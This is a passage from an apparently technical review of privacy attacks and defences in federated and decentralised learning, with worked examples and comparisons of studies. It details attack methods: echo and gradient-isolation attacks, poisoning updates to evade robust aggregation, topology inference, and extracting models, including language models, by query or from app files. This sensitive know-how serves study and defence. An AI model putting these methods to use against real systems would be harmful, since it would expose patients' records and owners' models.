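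A neighbour connected to all the victim's other neighbours can calculate the average from which the victim started the round and subtract it from the model the victim sends. This leaves the victim's latest gradient, which is what a federated server would receive. Extra links reduce what each model reveals about its owner's data, but they also give a dishonest node more models to combine. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no network avoids both kinds of leakage.

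A malicious neighbour can increase the leak with the echo attack, which sends the victim an exaggerated copy of the victim's own model. The victim averages this copy with the other models and ends up fitting its own data even more closely. In the network of 36 users, the victim's generalisation error averaged about ten times that of untargeted users. The leak remained high after the models had converged, because the echoes had influenced the whole network. Victims with few neighbours were the most exposed. A participant in a federation cannot carry out this attack, because it never receives another participant's individual model.

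### The case that removing the server helps

Ji and colleagues compared a node in a decentralised network with a dishonest federated server. Without secure aggregation, the server receives every node's gradient, whereas a node receives only its neighbours' gradients. They measured the leak as mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For a network with n nodes and m links, averaged over every possible position of the attacker, their proof gives

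leak to a node / leak to the server = 2m / (n(n − 1))

A node learns a fraction of what a server would, equal to the share of possible links that exist. A ring of ten hospitals has 10 of 45 possible links, so a node learns 22 per cent as much as a server. It would learn as much as a server only if every node were linked to every other.

The result is in effect a count of how many other nodes each attacker can see, so it follows almost directly from the choice of attackers. It also leaves out what an attacker could learn about more distant nodes from a neighbour's model over many rounds.

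Ji and colleagues used gradient inversion, in which an attacker searches for images that would have produced the gradient it received. In a network of ten nodes, an attacking node with four neighbours reconstructed its neighbours' images better than those of the other five nodes. The federated server's reconstructions were the clearest overall, but as the researchers added links, the attacking node's reconstructions improved until they were about as good as the server's.

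Ji and colleagues also tried two membership inference attacks, which gave inconsistent results. They take this as a reason to distrust the findings of Pasquini and colleagues, who relied on a single type of attack. Pasquini and colleagues had expected stronger attacks to find more in both kinds of system without changing the difference between them much, but they did not test this.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, also found a privacy advantage for decentralised learning, but with a different training method. Auxiliary variables on each link push the models at its two ends towards agreement, which replaces model averaging. Random starting values for these variables hide the gradients. An attacker can still recover the change in a node's gradient from one round to the next, and the sum of the gradients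 across a connected group of honest nodes. If a gradient goes from 0.50 to 0.47, for example, the attacker learns that it fell by 0.03 but not either value. These changes approach zero as training converges, so later rounds reveal little.

With logistic regression, a simple classifier, decentralised learning lost its advantage over federated learning because the changes were enough to reconstruct the training records. With neural networks on 50 nodes, reconstructed images were consistently worse than in federated learning, and a membership inference attack also revealed less. The advantage shrank as more nodes became dishonest, and image reconstruction worked equally well in both systems when only one honest node was left. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results are hard to compare directly with those of Pasquini and colleagues because the training methods differ.

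### How much the choice of attacker explains

Touat and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees the whole system, regularly collecting every node's current model and testing it on that node's own records. The attacker also uses the threshold that gives the highest attack accuracy, which nobody could find without already knowing which records are members. The results are an upper bound on what anyone could learn by applying this score to one model at a time, and a real neighbour would usually do worse. An attacker who used a better score or combined several models might learn more.

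| Study | Attacker in decentralised learning | Attacker in federated learning | Which system leaks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | A neighbour, who may be able to choose its links | Another participant, or the server | Decentralised, compared with a participant; a well-connected neighbour can match the server |
| Ji and colleagues | One node, averaged over all positions | The server | Federated, without secure aggregation |
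| Yu and colleagues | A group of dishonest nodes, and eavesdroppers on unencrypted links | An attacker who sees every node's gradient | Federated for neural networks; no difference for logistic regression |
| Touat and colleagues | An observer who sees every node's model | None | Not compared |

Pasquini and Ji largely agree when the attackers are the same. Ji and colleagues also calculated the leak to a participant that sees only the average of everyone's gradients, as an ordinary member of a federation does. This was the lowest leak of their four cases, and the leak to a node in decentralised learning without secure aggregation was always higher. Pasquini and colleagues also found that a neighbour learned more than a federated participant.

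The remaining dispute is whether a neighbour can attack as effectively as a dishonest server. Ji and colleagues criticise Pasquini and colleagues for assuming that the server is honest, but Pasquini and colleagues also analysed a dishonest one. Their argument that a neighbour can match a dishonest server requires the neighbour to be linked to all the victim's other neighbours. No hospital has those links in a fixed ring of ten hospitals, so a hospital can isolate a neighbour's exact gradient only in the first round or after the models have converged. In a network where nodes choose their own neighbours, an attacker could add the links.

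Which system is safer for a hospital therefore depends on whom the hospital has reason to distrust. Suppose every party, including a server, has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest. In a federation, the chance that a dishonest party sees a given hospital's individual updates is 5 per cent. In a ring, either of two neighbours could be dishonest, so the chance is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. With four neighbours it is 19 per cent. If the server's chance of being dishonest were 20 per cent and each hospital's were still 5 per cent, decentralised learning would be safer with either two or four neighbours. A dishonest server would also see the updates of all ten hospitals, whereas a dishonest hospital in the ring would see those of two.

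The operator of a central service that collects the X-rays does not need membership inference, because it already has the records. The service's customers can test only the finished model, not the less blended models that neighbours exchange during decentralised training.

### Mixing, changing neighbours and uneven data

Touat and colleagues looked for features of a decentralised network that reduce membership leakage. They simulated 150 nodes, or 60 for the largest image model, training on four datasets: colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and shopping records (Purchase-100). The nodes worked asynchronously, each waking at its own interval.

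They first compared two ways of combining models. In ordinary gossip learning, a node averages each arriving model with its own, trains, and later sends the result to one random neighbour. In their alternative, SAMO, a node stores the models it receives until it wakes, averages them all at once with its own, trains, and sends the result to every neighbour. Using SAMO, they then compared fixed neighbours with neighbours that change during training. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four collections when the models were most accurate.

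| Neighbours and method | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, ordinary gossip | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.7–15.7% |
| Five, SAMO | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.7–16.1% |
| Two, fixed | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| Two, changing | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

SAMO made the models more accurate but hardly changed how much membership information they leaked. Changing neighbours had a much larger effect on the leak. In the worst case, the attacker could identify 92 per cent of members when neighbours were fixed and 20 per cent when they changed, while wrongly labelling only 1 per cent of non-members as members.

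The explanation that Touat and colleagues give is that better mixing leaves less of any one node's data visible in its model. Suppose the nodes average their models repeatedly without training. After t rounds in a fixed network, the remaining distance from the overall average is at most

λ₂ᵗ × (original distance)

where λ₂ is a number that depends on the network, the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights W. In a ring of ten hospitals with equal weights, λ₂ is 0.87, so no more than 26 per cent of the original distance remains after ten rounds. In a ring of 150 nodes it is 0.9994, and up to 86 per cent could remain after 250 rounds. In their simulations of averaging alone, changing the neighbours made the differences disappear much faster.

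The test with two fixed neighbours was an extreme case. If every node has exactly two links, the network must be a single ring or several separate rings. In a randomly drawn network, some nodes may therefore have had no route to certain others, which would have prevented their models from mixing.

On CIFAR-10, adding neighbours made the models more accurate and the attack weaker, but reduced the benefit of changing neighbours. Ten changing neighbours gave almost the same results as 25 fixed ones and required sending 60% fewer models.

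Both measures would probably protect less well against a real neighbour than these results suggest. The simulated observer already sees every model, so extra links give it no new information. A dishonest hospital with 25 neighbours instead of two would receive models from 23 more potential victims. Changing neighbours would also connect it to more nodes over time. If a node in a network of 150 drew two new neighbours at random in each of 250 rounds, it would connect to about 97 per cent of the others at least once. The attacker would learn less from each model but receive models from far more nodes.

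Touat and colleagues found that uneven data made the membership attack more accurate throughout training. They gave nodes very different mixtures of customer types from the shopping dataset, which also reduced the best model accuracy from 77.4 to 52.4 per cent. Changing neighbours helped but could not fully offset the effect. This is a concern for a hospital with unusual patients, because its updates differ most from those of other participants.

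Averages can also understate the risk to the most exposed people. To simulate worst cases, the researchers gave some training records false labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. The attacker identified up to 100 per cent of these records at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Changing neighbours reduced this maximum only slightly for most of the data, but greatly for the shopping records.

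Models that overfitted their local data early in training also kept leaking membership information even after their generalisation error had improved. In the shopping dataset, models with the same generalisation error leaked very different amounts. This complicates Pasquini and colleagues' comparison, because they matched federated and decentralised models on that error.

The attack accuracies are high partly because each node had so little data. Dividing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images among 150 nodes leaves at most 333 each, which even a small neural network can largely memorise. A hospital with thousands of X-rays should see less overfitting if it trains a model of similar size. The models had at most 1.3 million parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a language model with billions of parameters that several organisations fine-tune together.

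### Choosing a threshold without the answers

A real participant has to set its threshold without knowing the victim's records. In *EdgeLeakage* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the attacker uses its own data to set it. The attacker knows which records its local model trained on, so it can learn how the model responds to members and non-members and apply the same distinction to other participants. Unlike many other membership attacks, this does not require training imitation models. The system has no permanent server, and the participants take turns combining the updates.

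The results are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 82 per cent for different numbers of participants, but also that it fell from 83 to 40 per cent on CIFAR-10 as the number rose from two to five. They used both balanced and unbalanced sets of records, which might explain part of the difference. An attacker who always guesses "member" scores well if most of the records are members. On a balanced set, 40 per cent is worse than random guessing. The experiment shows how a participant could set a threshold, but it is weak evidence about how well the attack would work among ten hospitals.

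### Poisoning a model to expose a record

A participant can also change the model to make members easier to recognise. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li et al., 2025) describes such an attack on federated learning. The attacker already has a copy of the record it wants to check. It gives the record a false label, calculates the update that would teach the model this label, and sends that update to the server. If an honest participant is training on the same record with the correct label, its updates push the model back towards that label, so the model is more likely to keep the false label when nobody else has the record.

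Suppose the record is an X-ray showing pneumonia, and the model's only other label is "healthy". Without poisoning, the model might give pneumonia a probability of 0.95 if the X-ray was in the training set and 0.70 if it was not. The modified prediction entropy would be 0.005 and 0.21, respectively. With poisoning, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.20, which give scores of 0.02 and 2.6. The gap is about twelve times as large, so the attacker can set a threshold with much more confidence.

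A robust aggregation rule might reject an update based only on false labels, because it would point in an unusual direction. The attacker therefore adds a second update, computed from correctly labelled records:

malicious update = α · (update from false labels) + (update from correct labels)

The attacker chooses the correctly labelled records and the number α so that the combined update points as far from the honest updates as possible without standing out. Its angle to any honest update must not exceed the largest angle between two honest updates. If the two most different hospitals send updates 50 degrees apart, the attacker keeps its own within 50 degrees of every honest update. A filter may then discard an honest hospital's update as the outlier.

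Mo and colleagues report that the attack evaded every robust rule they examined. In the stronger version, the attacker knows the honest participants' updates, which an ordinary member of a federation does not. In the weaker version, the attacker uses only the updates of the clients it controls. They propose removing the updates whose directions differ most from the rest, but found that this defence only partly reduced the attack's success.

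In a federation, an attacker who gets a positive result learns that some participant has the record, but not which one. A neighbour in decentralised learning could poison one hospital's model and then inspect its next model, so a positive result would point more clearly to that hospital. Mo and colleagues tested only systems with a server, so it is unknown how well this would work.

### Working out who is connected to whom

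Knowing the topology can help an attacker choose a target, because a hospital with few neighbours reveals more through its model and is more vulnerable to echoes. To isolate a victim's gradient, an attacker also has to know which other models went into the victim's average.

Pasquini and colleagues describe how an attacker can work out which nodes' models a victim averaged with its own. The attacker tries different groups of its neighbours, averages the models they sent in the last round, and looks for the average closest to the victim's new model. Suppose the victim sent 0.2 for one parameter, while nodes A, B and C sent 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the victim now sends 0.41. The average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.40, so the victim probably averaged its model with those of A and B. One parameter could match by coincidence, but a match across a whole model is strong evidence. The method works even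 if neighbours change, as long as the attacker stays connected to the victim for two consecutive rounds. It finds the exact group only if the attacker is connected to everyone in it.

In *From Models to Network Topologies*, Feng, Gao and colleagues tried to reconstruct whole networks of 10 to 87 nodes. Nodes that exchange models end up with similar ones, so an attacker can look for links by comparing the direction of two models' parameters. An attacker that also has the nodes' data can test how well one node's model works on another's records. The table shows the results of their own methods on six datasets. AUC is the chance that the attacker scores a randomly chosen linked pair higher than an unlinked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

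| What the attacker has | F1 score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all data and some known links | 0.85–0.89 | 0.83–0.87 |
| All models and some known links | 0.79–0.83 | 0.72–0.80 |
| All models and all data | 0.66–0.89 | 0.69–0.88 |
| All models only | 0.59–0.67 | 0.76–0.81 |

The F1 scores overstate how well the attacks that start with known links work. In the same tests, logistic regression had an F1 of about 0.80 but an AUC of about 0.50, so it had learned almost nothing about which nodes were linked. An attacker with only the models had about the same AUC as one that also knew some links. When the attacker had all models and data but no known links, simpler or older methods had higher F1 scores than the researchers' own method on four of the six collections.

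All four attackers have every node's model, which a hospital in a ring does not. Feng and colleagues described a more realistic attacker with only some of the models but did not test it. Longer local training made the network easier to reconstruct because each model overfitted more. Adding noise for differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can reveal, lowered the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.69 in a ten-node network. Uneven data also made the links harder to find because even connected nodes had less similar models. If hospitals have very different patients, their connections may therefore be easier to hide, although they may have more difficulty hiding whose records they used.

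## Proofs and tests of defences against membership inference

A node in training has to send something to the others, so defences against membership inference make what it sends less revealing. The node can add noise, hide its update in a sum with other nodes' updates, or train in a way that memorises less. Researchers have proved that some of these defences limit what any attacker could learn, but they have tested others only against particular attacks.

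### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what an observer sees. Suppose D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one patient's record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set Y of possible observations,

Pr[M(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ Y] + δ

A small ε means that both training sets lead to almost the same observations. δ is a small number, such as 0.00001, that allows for rare failures.

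This puts a ceiling on membership inference. Let Y be all the observations that would make an attacker answer "member". The left side is then the share of members the attacker finds, and the probability on the right is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. If there are equal numbers of each, no attack can be right more often than

(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1)

The table gives the ceilings when δ is small enough to ignore.

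| ε | Highest possible attack accuracy | Most members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

These limits hold even for an attacker who already has every other record, so a real attack may be much less successful than they allow. The limits also depend on what counts as a record. Some proofs cover a single X-ray, while others cover everything a hospital contributes, which usually takes more noise.

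### Clipping and noise

To train with differential privacy, a hospital usually clips its gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, and then adds random noise. If the limit is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding any X-ray to the training set, however unusual, then changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. For one release with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, a standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 9.7 times the clipping limit. Each training step releases another noisy gradient, so the privacy loss builds up.

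Touat and colleagues added clipping and noise to their gossip simulations. Attack accuracy and model accuracy fell, most clearly when ε was below 25. Networks with changing neighbours and ε = 50 had more accurate models and less successful attacks than networks with fixed neighbours and ε = 25. But the formula allows an almost perfect attack at either value, so these results show only that the noise hindered the attack the researchers tested.

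The amount of noise depends heavily on who adds it. A hospital that trusts nobody has to protect its update alone, whereas a trusted operator can add noise once, to the average. Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025), in *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, compare the two for n nodes that each hold one number between 0 and 1. With a trusted operator, the expected squared error of the average is

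2 · ln(1.25/δ) / (ε² · n²)

If each node adds its own noise independently, the typical error is √n times larger. With 1,024 nodes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, it is 0.05 with a trusted operator and 1.5 without one, and an error of 1.5 makes the average useless. With ten hospitals, the error would be 4.8 even with a trusted operator, because so small a group cannot hide a hospital's whole contribution. Protecting single X-rays takes less noise, since each has less effect on the hospital's number.

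A central service that trains on pooled records can add less noise than nodes that each add their own independently, so its model can be more accurate, but its operator holds the records. Correlated noise is meant to match that accuracy without a trusted operator. The nodes choose their noise so that most of it cancels when they combine their updates.

### Masks that cancel, and nodes that disappear

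Secure aggregation uses random numbers, called masks, that cancel completely. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret mask, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 7 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C.

| Hospital | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +7 +3 | 10.2 |
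| B | 0.4 | −7 +5 | −1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | −3 −5 | −7.5 |

The messages add up to the correct total, 1.1, but no single message reveals a hospital's value. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range, so each message looks random.

If C loses its connection before sending, A's and B's messages add up to 8.6 instead of 0.6. A and B can repair the total by revealing the masks they shared with C, 3 and 5, which the server then subtracts. But if C's message was only late, the server can remove both masks from −7.5 and recover C's value of 0.5. An attacker who can delay messages could cause this deliberately. Practical protocols prevent the server from recovering C's value this way by adding a second mask that only C knows at first.

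Secure aggregation hides the individual values but does not protect the total. Pasquini and colleagues describe how an attacker with two nodes in a decentralised network can exploit this. One node joins a sum that includes the victim, and the other joins a sum over the same nodes without the victim. If the totals are 1.1 and 0.6, the victim's value is 0.5. In a fully connected network, the second node can get the same result by pretending that the victim has dropped out. Adding noise before masking reduces what the attacker learns from the difference.

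### Whether distance protects

El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* that an attacker who follows the protocol can often undo the mixing of updates between nodes. A hospital several steps from the attacker may therefore be at risk, even though its updates fade as they pass from node to node.

Suppose three hospitals form a line, with the attacker at one end, B in the middle and C at the other end. They average one number each, with no training, and each give every neighbour's number a weight of one third. The attacker holds 0.3, B holds 0.6 and C holds 1.2. B first sends the attacker 0.6. After one round of averaging, B holds (0.3 + 0.6 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.7 and sends that. The attacker calculates 3 × 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is C's value, without receiving a message from C. In a larger network, each message gives the attacker another linear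 equation, and the attacker solves these equations together.

Training makes this harder because each step adds new gradients, which are also unknown. El Mrini and colleagues treat each node's gradient as nearly constant over a short period, estimate it from all the messages, then reconstruct the data from that estimate. They tested this on a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end. With colour photographs and a simple classifier, the attacker recovered recognisable images from up to 28 nodes away. With handwritten digits and a small neural network, the attack reached 26 nodes away. Recovering an image reveals more than membership inference does because it exposes the record itself.

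The conditions favoured the attacker, which knew the whole network and all the weights. Each node held a single image, and the learning rate was so small (0.00001 or 0.000001) that the gradients barely changed. A hospital training on thousands of X-rays at a normal learning rate would be a much harder target. Undoing the mixing also magnifies errors. In the line of three nodes, an error of 0.01 in B's second message becomes 0.03 in the estimate of C's value. The error would grow with distance, so noise should protect distant nodes more than near ones.

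Secure aggregation alone does not stop the attack. The attacker still receives one combined message per round, as if it had a single neighbour, and the attacker in the line of 31 had only one neighbour to begin with. Changing neighbours does not stop the attack either if the attacker knows who exchanged models in each round. An ordinary participant in a federation is less able to carry out the attack, because it cannot separate the hospitals' contributions to the overall average if the same hospitals take part every time.

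The equations for plain averaging depend only on the network, so an organiser can work out before any exchange which nodes would be exposed. In tests on real social networks, the number of neighbours an attacker had was the best predictor of how many other nodes it could reconstruct.

### Noise that a node adds and later removes

Sabater and colleagues designed their protocol, INCA, to leave an attacker with too few equations. Each node adds a small amount of permanent noise to its value, splits the result into equal parts and releases one part per round. It also adds fresh temporary noise each round and removes it in the next. Suppose the value with its permanent noise is 0.6, and the node spreads it over three rounds with temporary noise of 5 and then −3. It contributes

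0.2 + 5 = 5.2

0.2 − 5 − 3 = −7.8

0.2 + 3 = 3.2

These add up to 0.6. Between rounds, the nodes mix what they hold with what they receive, so the attacker has to work out both the values and the temporary noise.

The proof covers an attacker who knows who sent a message to whom in every round but can read only some of the messages, either by intercepting them or by controlling some of the nodes. Each message between honest nodes that the attacker cannot read can be drawn as an arrow from sender to recipient. If every honest node can reach every other by following the arrows from all the rounds, the permanent noise can be almost as small as the noise a trusted operator would add. With 1,024 nodes and ε = 0.1, the typical error is 0.09 even if the attacker controls 70 per cent of the nodes, compared with 1.5 when each node protects itself alone.

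A fixed ring does not meet the conditions. Sabater and colleagues prove that their guarantee is unavailable if nobody changes neighbours and the attacker reads every message from two honest nodes, and a dishonest hospital in the ring reads everything its two neighbours send. The equation-solving attack is a reason for caution, although the lack of a guarantee does not mean that an attack will succeed.

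The temporary noise also makes INCA less vulnerable to dropouts than protocols that use masks shared between pairs of nodes. A node that returns before the last round can still cancel its noise. If it leaves permanently, the noise it has not yet removed stays in the average, but there is less of it because a node that releases only a small part of its value each round needs less temporary noise. Sabater and colleagues simulated 200 nodes, a tenth of them dishonest, and made 5 to 20 per cent of the nodes leave permanently. INCA's average was more accurate than those of two older protocols, GOPA and Cor-DP-DME. GOPA, which has a second stage for removing the masks of missing nodes, came close only when a single node left during that stage.

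The guarantee assumes that even dishonest nodes follow the protocol and only study what they receive. It also covers only a single average. Training would need a new average after every step, and the privacy loss would add up.

### Private learning without a full set of links

Pasquini and colleagues concluded that, with the protections available in 2022, private decentralised learning requires every node to be linked to every other. Secure aggregation among a few neighbours hides each model among only a few others, and the fewer nodes there are to share the noise, the more each must add. Linking every node to every other solves both problems, but each node must then handle as much traffic as the server in federated learning.

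INCA shows that nodes can calculate an average privately without full connection if they follow the rules and keep changing neighbours. In simulations with 5,000 nodes, half of them dishonest, the conditions for the proof held in all 100,000 runs when each node sent slightly more than 15 messages, whereas full connection would require 4,999. The claim that full connection is necessary remains reasonable for secure aggregation in a fixed, sparse network, and INCA does not address nodes that send false values. For ten hospitals, the dispute hardly matters in practice, because full connection requires only nine links each.

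### A cheaper scheme with a weaker guarantee

*Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Frey and colleagues, 2024) presents ZIP-DL, a method that avoids repeated averaging. Each node sends a different noisy copy of its model to each neighbour and keeps one for itself. Suppose a node with two neighbours draws 3, −1 and 4. It subtracts their mean, 2, to get noise of 1, −3 and 2, which adds up to zero. If the true parameter is 0.5, the node sends 1.5 and −2.5 and keeps 2.5. The average of all models across the network stays correct, and two neighbours that compare their copies still lack the one the node kept.

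The guarantee limits what one node can learn about another from the messages it receives, and it extends to groups of colluding nodes. It does not cover an eavesdropper who reads all the messages. The proof also assumes that noise in a model produces similarly well-behaved noise in its gradient. One factor in the bound more than doubles with every training step, so the bound soon becomes too loose to guarantee much privacy over a long training run.

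The simulations used 128 nodes with six neighbours each and about 390 photographs per node, mostly of two kinds of object. ZIP-DL added noise a quarter of the size of a typical gradient. This made an attack that matches models to the nodes that trained them succeed 52 percentage points less often, and lowered model accuracy by 4 points. Muffliato, an older method that averages ten times per training step, had to send 10.5 times as much data as ZIP-DL to reach 50 per cent accuracy with about the same protection against this attack. ZIP-DL also gave more accurate models for the same level of membership leakage.

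The attacks were each run on one model at a time. ZIP-DL draws new noise every round, so an attacker who combines many rounds could average some of it away, especially late in training when the models change slowly. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best against attacks that do not combine rounds.

### Hospitals that defend themselves together

*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for federated learning in which only some clients want protection from attackers who follow a model throughout training. These clients form a coalition and divide the types of record between them, so each trains on only part of its data in any round. Later, they bring back some of the unused records that help the model most, while discouraging overconfident answers on them. They also shift part of their models by random amounts that cancel out when the server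 averages the models.

With two of ten clients in the coalition, the AUC averaged over seven attacks fell from 0.77 to 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. (The paper gives 0.52, but its seven results average 0.54.) Model accuracy fell from 46 to 45 per cent. When the attacker wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of non-members, it found 1.6 per cent of members, down from about 7 per cent. That is still sixteen times what random guessing would find, so some patients would remain exposed.

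The coalition's method compared best with clipping and noise when all ten clients defended themselves. Clipping and noise lowered model accuracy by 16 points, and the strongest attack still had an AUC of 0.98. The coalition's method lowered accuracy by 4 points, and the attack's AUC was 0.69. Most of the protection seems to come from training on fewer records. In a test with half the clients in the coalition, that measure alone reduced the strongest attack's AUC from 0.89 to 0.59. Adding the method's other two measures recovered some model accuracy without changing the AUC.

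An attacker who knew which clients belonged to the coalition could target their combined model, where the random shifts cancel. The strongest attack then had an AUC of 0.66 against a coalition of five. Very uneven data also weakened the defence, leaving another attack with an AUC of 0.66, down from 0.96 without protection. The method puts no formal limit on what a better attack might achieve, and it relies on the members being honest with each other.

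### Hidden updates can hide an attack

Secure aggregation protects dishonest hospitals as well as honest ones. In the example with three masks, suppose C replaces its value of 0.5 with 10. It sends 2 instead of −7.5, and the total rises from 1.1 to 10.6. The server can see that the total is too high, but all three messages look random, so it cannot tell which hospital cheated. A median would limit the damage, but the server cannot calculate one without the individual values.

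Noise causes a milder form of the same conflict. The server can still take a median of noisy updates, but noise makes honest updates differ more, which weakens the guarantee. Noise meant to cancel is harder to combine with robust rules, because if a node discards a neighbour's model as an outlier, the noise in that model no longer cancels, just as when a node drops out. Robust rules can also increase leakage, as clipping did in the echo attack.

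One compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups and then take the median of the group averages. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious. In groups of four, they can corrupt at most 10 of the 25 groups, so the median is safe. In groups of five, they could corrupt 10 of 20, and the median would no longer be reliable. Groups can therefore have at most four members if a majority of them must be clean, which means each client's values are hidden only among those of its group of four. Even this protection fails if the other three members are dishonest, because they can subtract their own values from the total.

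*FedBGS* (Turazza, Pietri and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining differential privacy with a trimmed mean and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. A blockchain records who may take part and stores a fingerprint of each shared model. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the model since it was stored, but not that it was trained honestly. The system also penalises clients whose models differ too much from the current loss, which could hurt a hospital with unusual patients and miss a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged. Adding encrypted numbers takes fairly little computation, but the trimmed mean also requires comparing them, which takes far more unless someone is allowed to see the individual updates.

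### What privacy costs a small device

For phones and sensors, the amount of data sent may determine which defence is practical. The neural network in the ZIP-DL simulations had 89,834 parameters, or about 0.36 megabytes at four bytes each. The table estimates how much data each of the 128 nodes would send per training step. The INCA figure is based on the 15 messages needed in the 5,000-node simulation and excludes the final step of sharing the result.

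| Method | Models sent | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP-DL, six neighbours | 6 | 2.2 MB |
| INCA, one new neighbour per round | about 15 | 5.4 MB |
| Muffliato, six neighbours, ten rounds | 60 | 22 MB |
| Every node linked to every other | 127 | 46 MB |

These amounts are manageable for a small model, but they grow in proportion to its size. With a billion parameters, even ZIP-DL would send 24 gigabytes per step. Secure aggregation with a mask for every pair of phones also adds cryptographic work. With 1,000 phones, each would have to agree on 999 masks.

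The coalition defence adds only about 20 kilobytes of traffic over the whole of training, but it increased training time by about 40 per cent on average. Bai and colleagues measured the training times on powerful desktop graphics cards, so the increase on a phone could be quite different. Dividing up the records reduced training time by about a quarter when used alone. Most of the extra time came from choosing which unused records to bring back. A device with little battery power could skip that step, but the model would be less accurate.

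## Experiments on querying edge models and on split models

Every answer from a trained model reveals a little about it. With enough answers, an attacker can copy the model or test whether somebody's record was in the training set. An attacker can often query an edge model far more times than a central provider would allow. Split inference adds risks because one party holds some of the model's layers and another receives the activations that pass between them.

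### Copying a model by asking it questions

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and uses the pairs to build a copy. If the model is simple enough, the copy can be exact. Suppose a model has two weights and a bias:

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The input (0, 0) returns b, (1, 0) returns w₁ + b, and (0, 1) returns w₂ + b. If the three answers are 5, 8 and 3, then b is 5, w₁ is 3 and w₂ is −2. Three queries are enough to find the three unknown numbers, provided that no answer can be predicted from the other two. If the attacker sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the answer would be 11, which the first two answers already imply, and w₂ would remain unknown.

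A neural network has many more unknowns. The small one in the ZIP-DL simulations had 89,834 parameters. If it returned probabilities for ten classes, each answer would supply at most nine independent numbers, so an attacker would need almost 10,000 answers to have as many equations as unknowns. The equations are also nonlinear and have more than one solution. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output the same. Isakov and colleagues explain that attackers can rebuild simple models such as decision trees perfectly, but copy a neural network by training a "student" network on the recorded pairs. The student learns to behave like the original without having the same parameters.

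Researchers judge a copy by its accuracy, which is how often it is right, and its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. If the original and the copy each misclassify 10 of 100 X-rays as healthy or ill, with no errors in common, both are 90 per cent accurate but they agree on only 80 X-rays. An attacker who wants a free diagnostic tool needs accuracy, while one who wants to test attacks on the copy before trying them on the original needs fidelity. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) warns that ordinary test data can overstate fidelity because it may never reach some branches of a decision tree.

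### How many queries a copy takes

Few researchers have tested query-based extraction on edge devices. *THEMIS* (2025), which proposes a watermark for models on phones, notes that most extraction research has targeted cloud services. The 2026 benchmarks below cover extraction in general, so they help show how many answers an attacker needs, but not how hard it is to get them from a particular device.

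*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compared twelve attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. In one common family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly up to about half of the benchmark's reference budget and then levelled off. One attack needed the fewest queries on graphs where linked items tend to be alike, but it became unstable on a graph where each item had about 37 links.

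More queries can make an extracted copy of a model worse. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) ran four attacks on language models with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. The table compares the results at the largest budget with those at 100 queries.

| Attack | Ability of the copy | Fidelity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | About the same | Much lower |
| SODA | Slightly higher | Much lower |
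| Model Leeching | Much lower | Lower |
| QEDKS | Lower | About the same |

A provider therefore cannot assume that cutting a customer's allowance from 10,000 queries to 1,000 will make a copy of its model worse. An attacker may also need so few queries that they look like normal use. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) tested extraction with 500 queries, which a hospital that X-rays 250 patients a day would send in two days. It also describes attackers who reduce the number of queries they need by choosing the inputs on which their current copy's predictions are least certain.

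The owner of a device may not need queries to extract a model, because the model file is stored on the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. In one 2024 project, researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. DeMistify, a tool from the same year, ran the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps by reusing the apps' own code, which often bypassed encryption and licence checks. Extraction by query matters more when the file is well protected or the attacker has only remote access.

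Stealing the file also makes other attacks easier. Another 2024 tool, REOM, converted 92.6 per cent of 244 compiled phone models back into a form that attackers can analyse. Deceptive inputs made with this access succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary attacks without it.

### Testing for a patient's record

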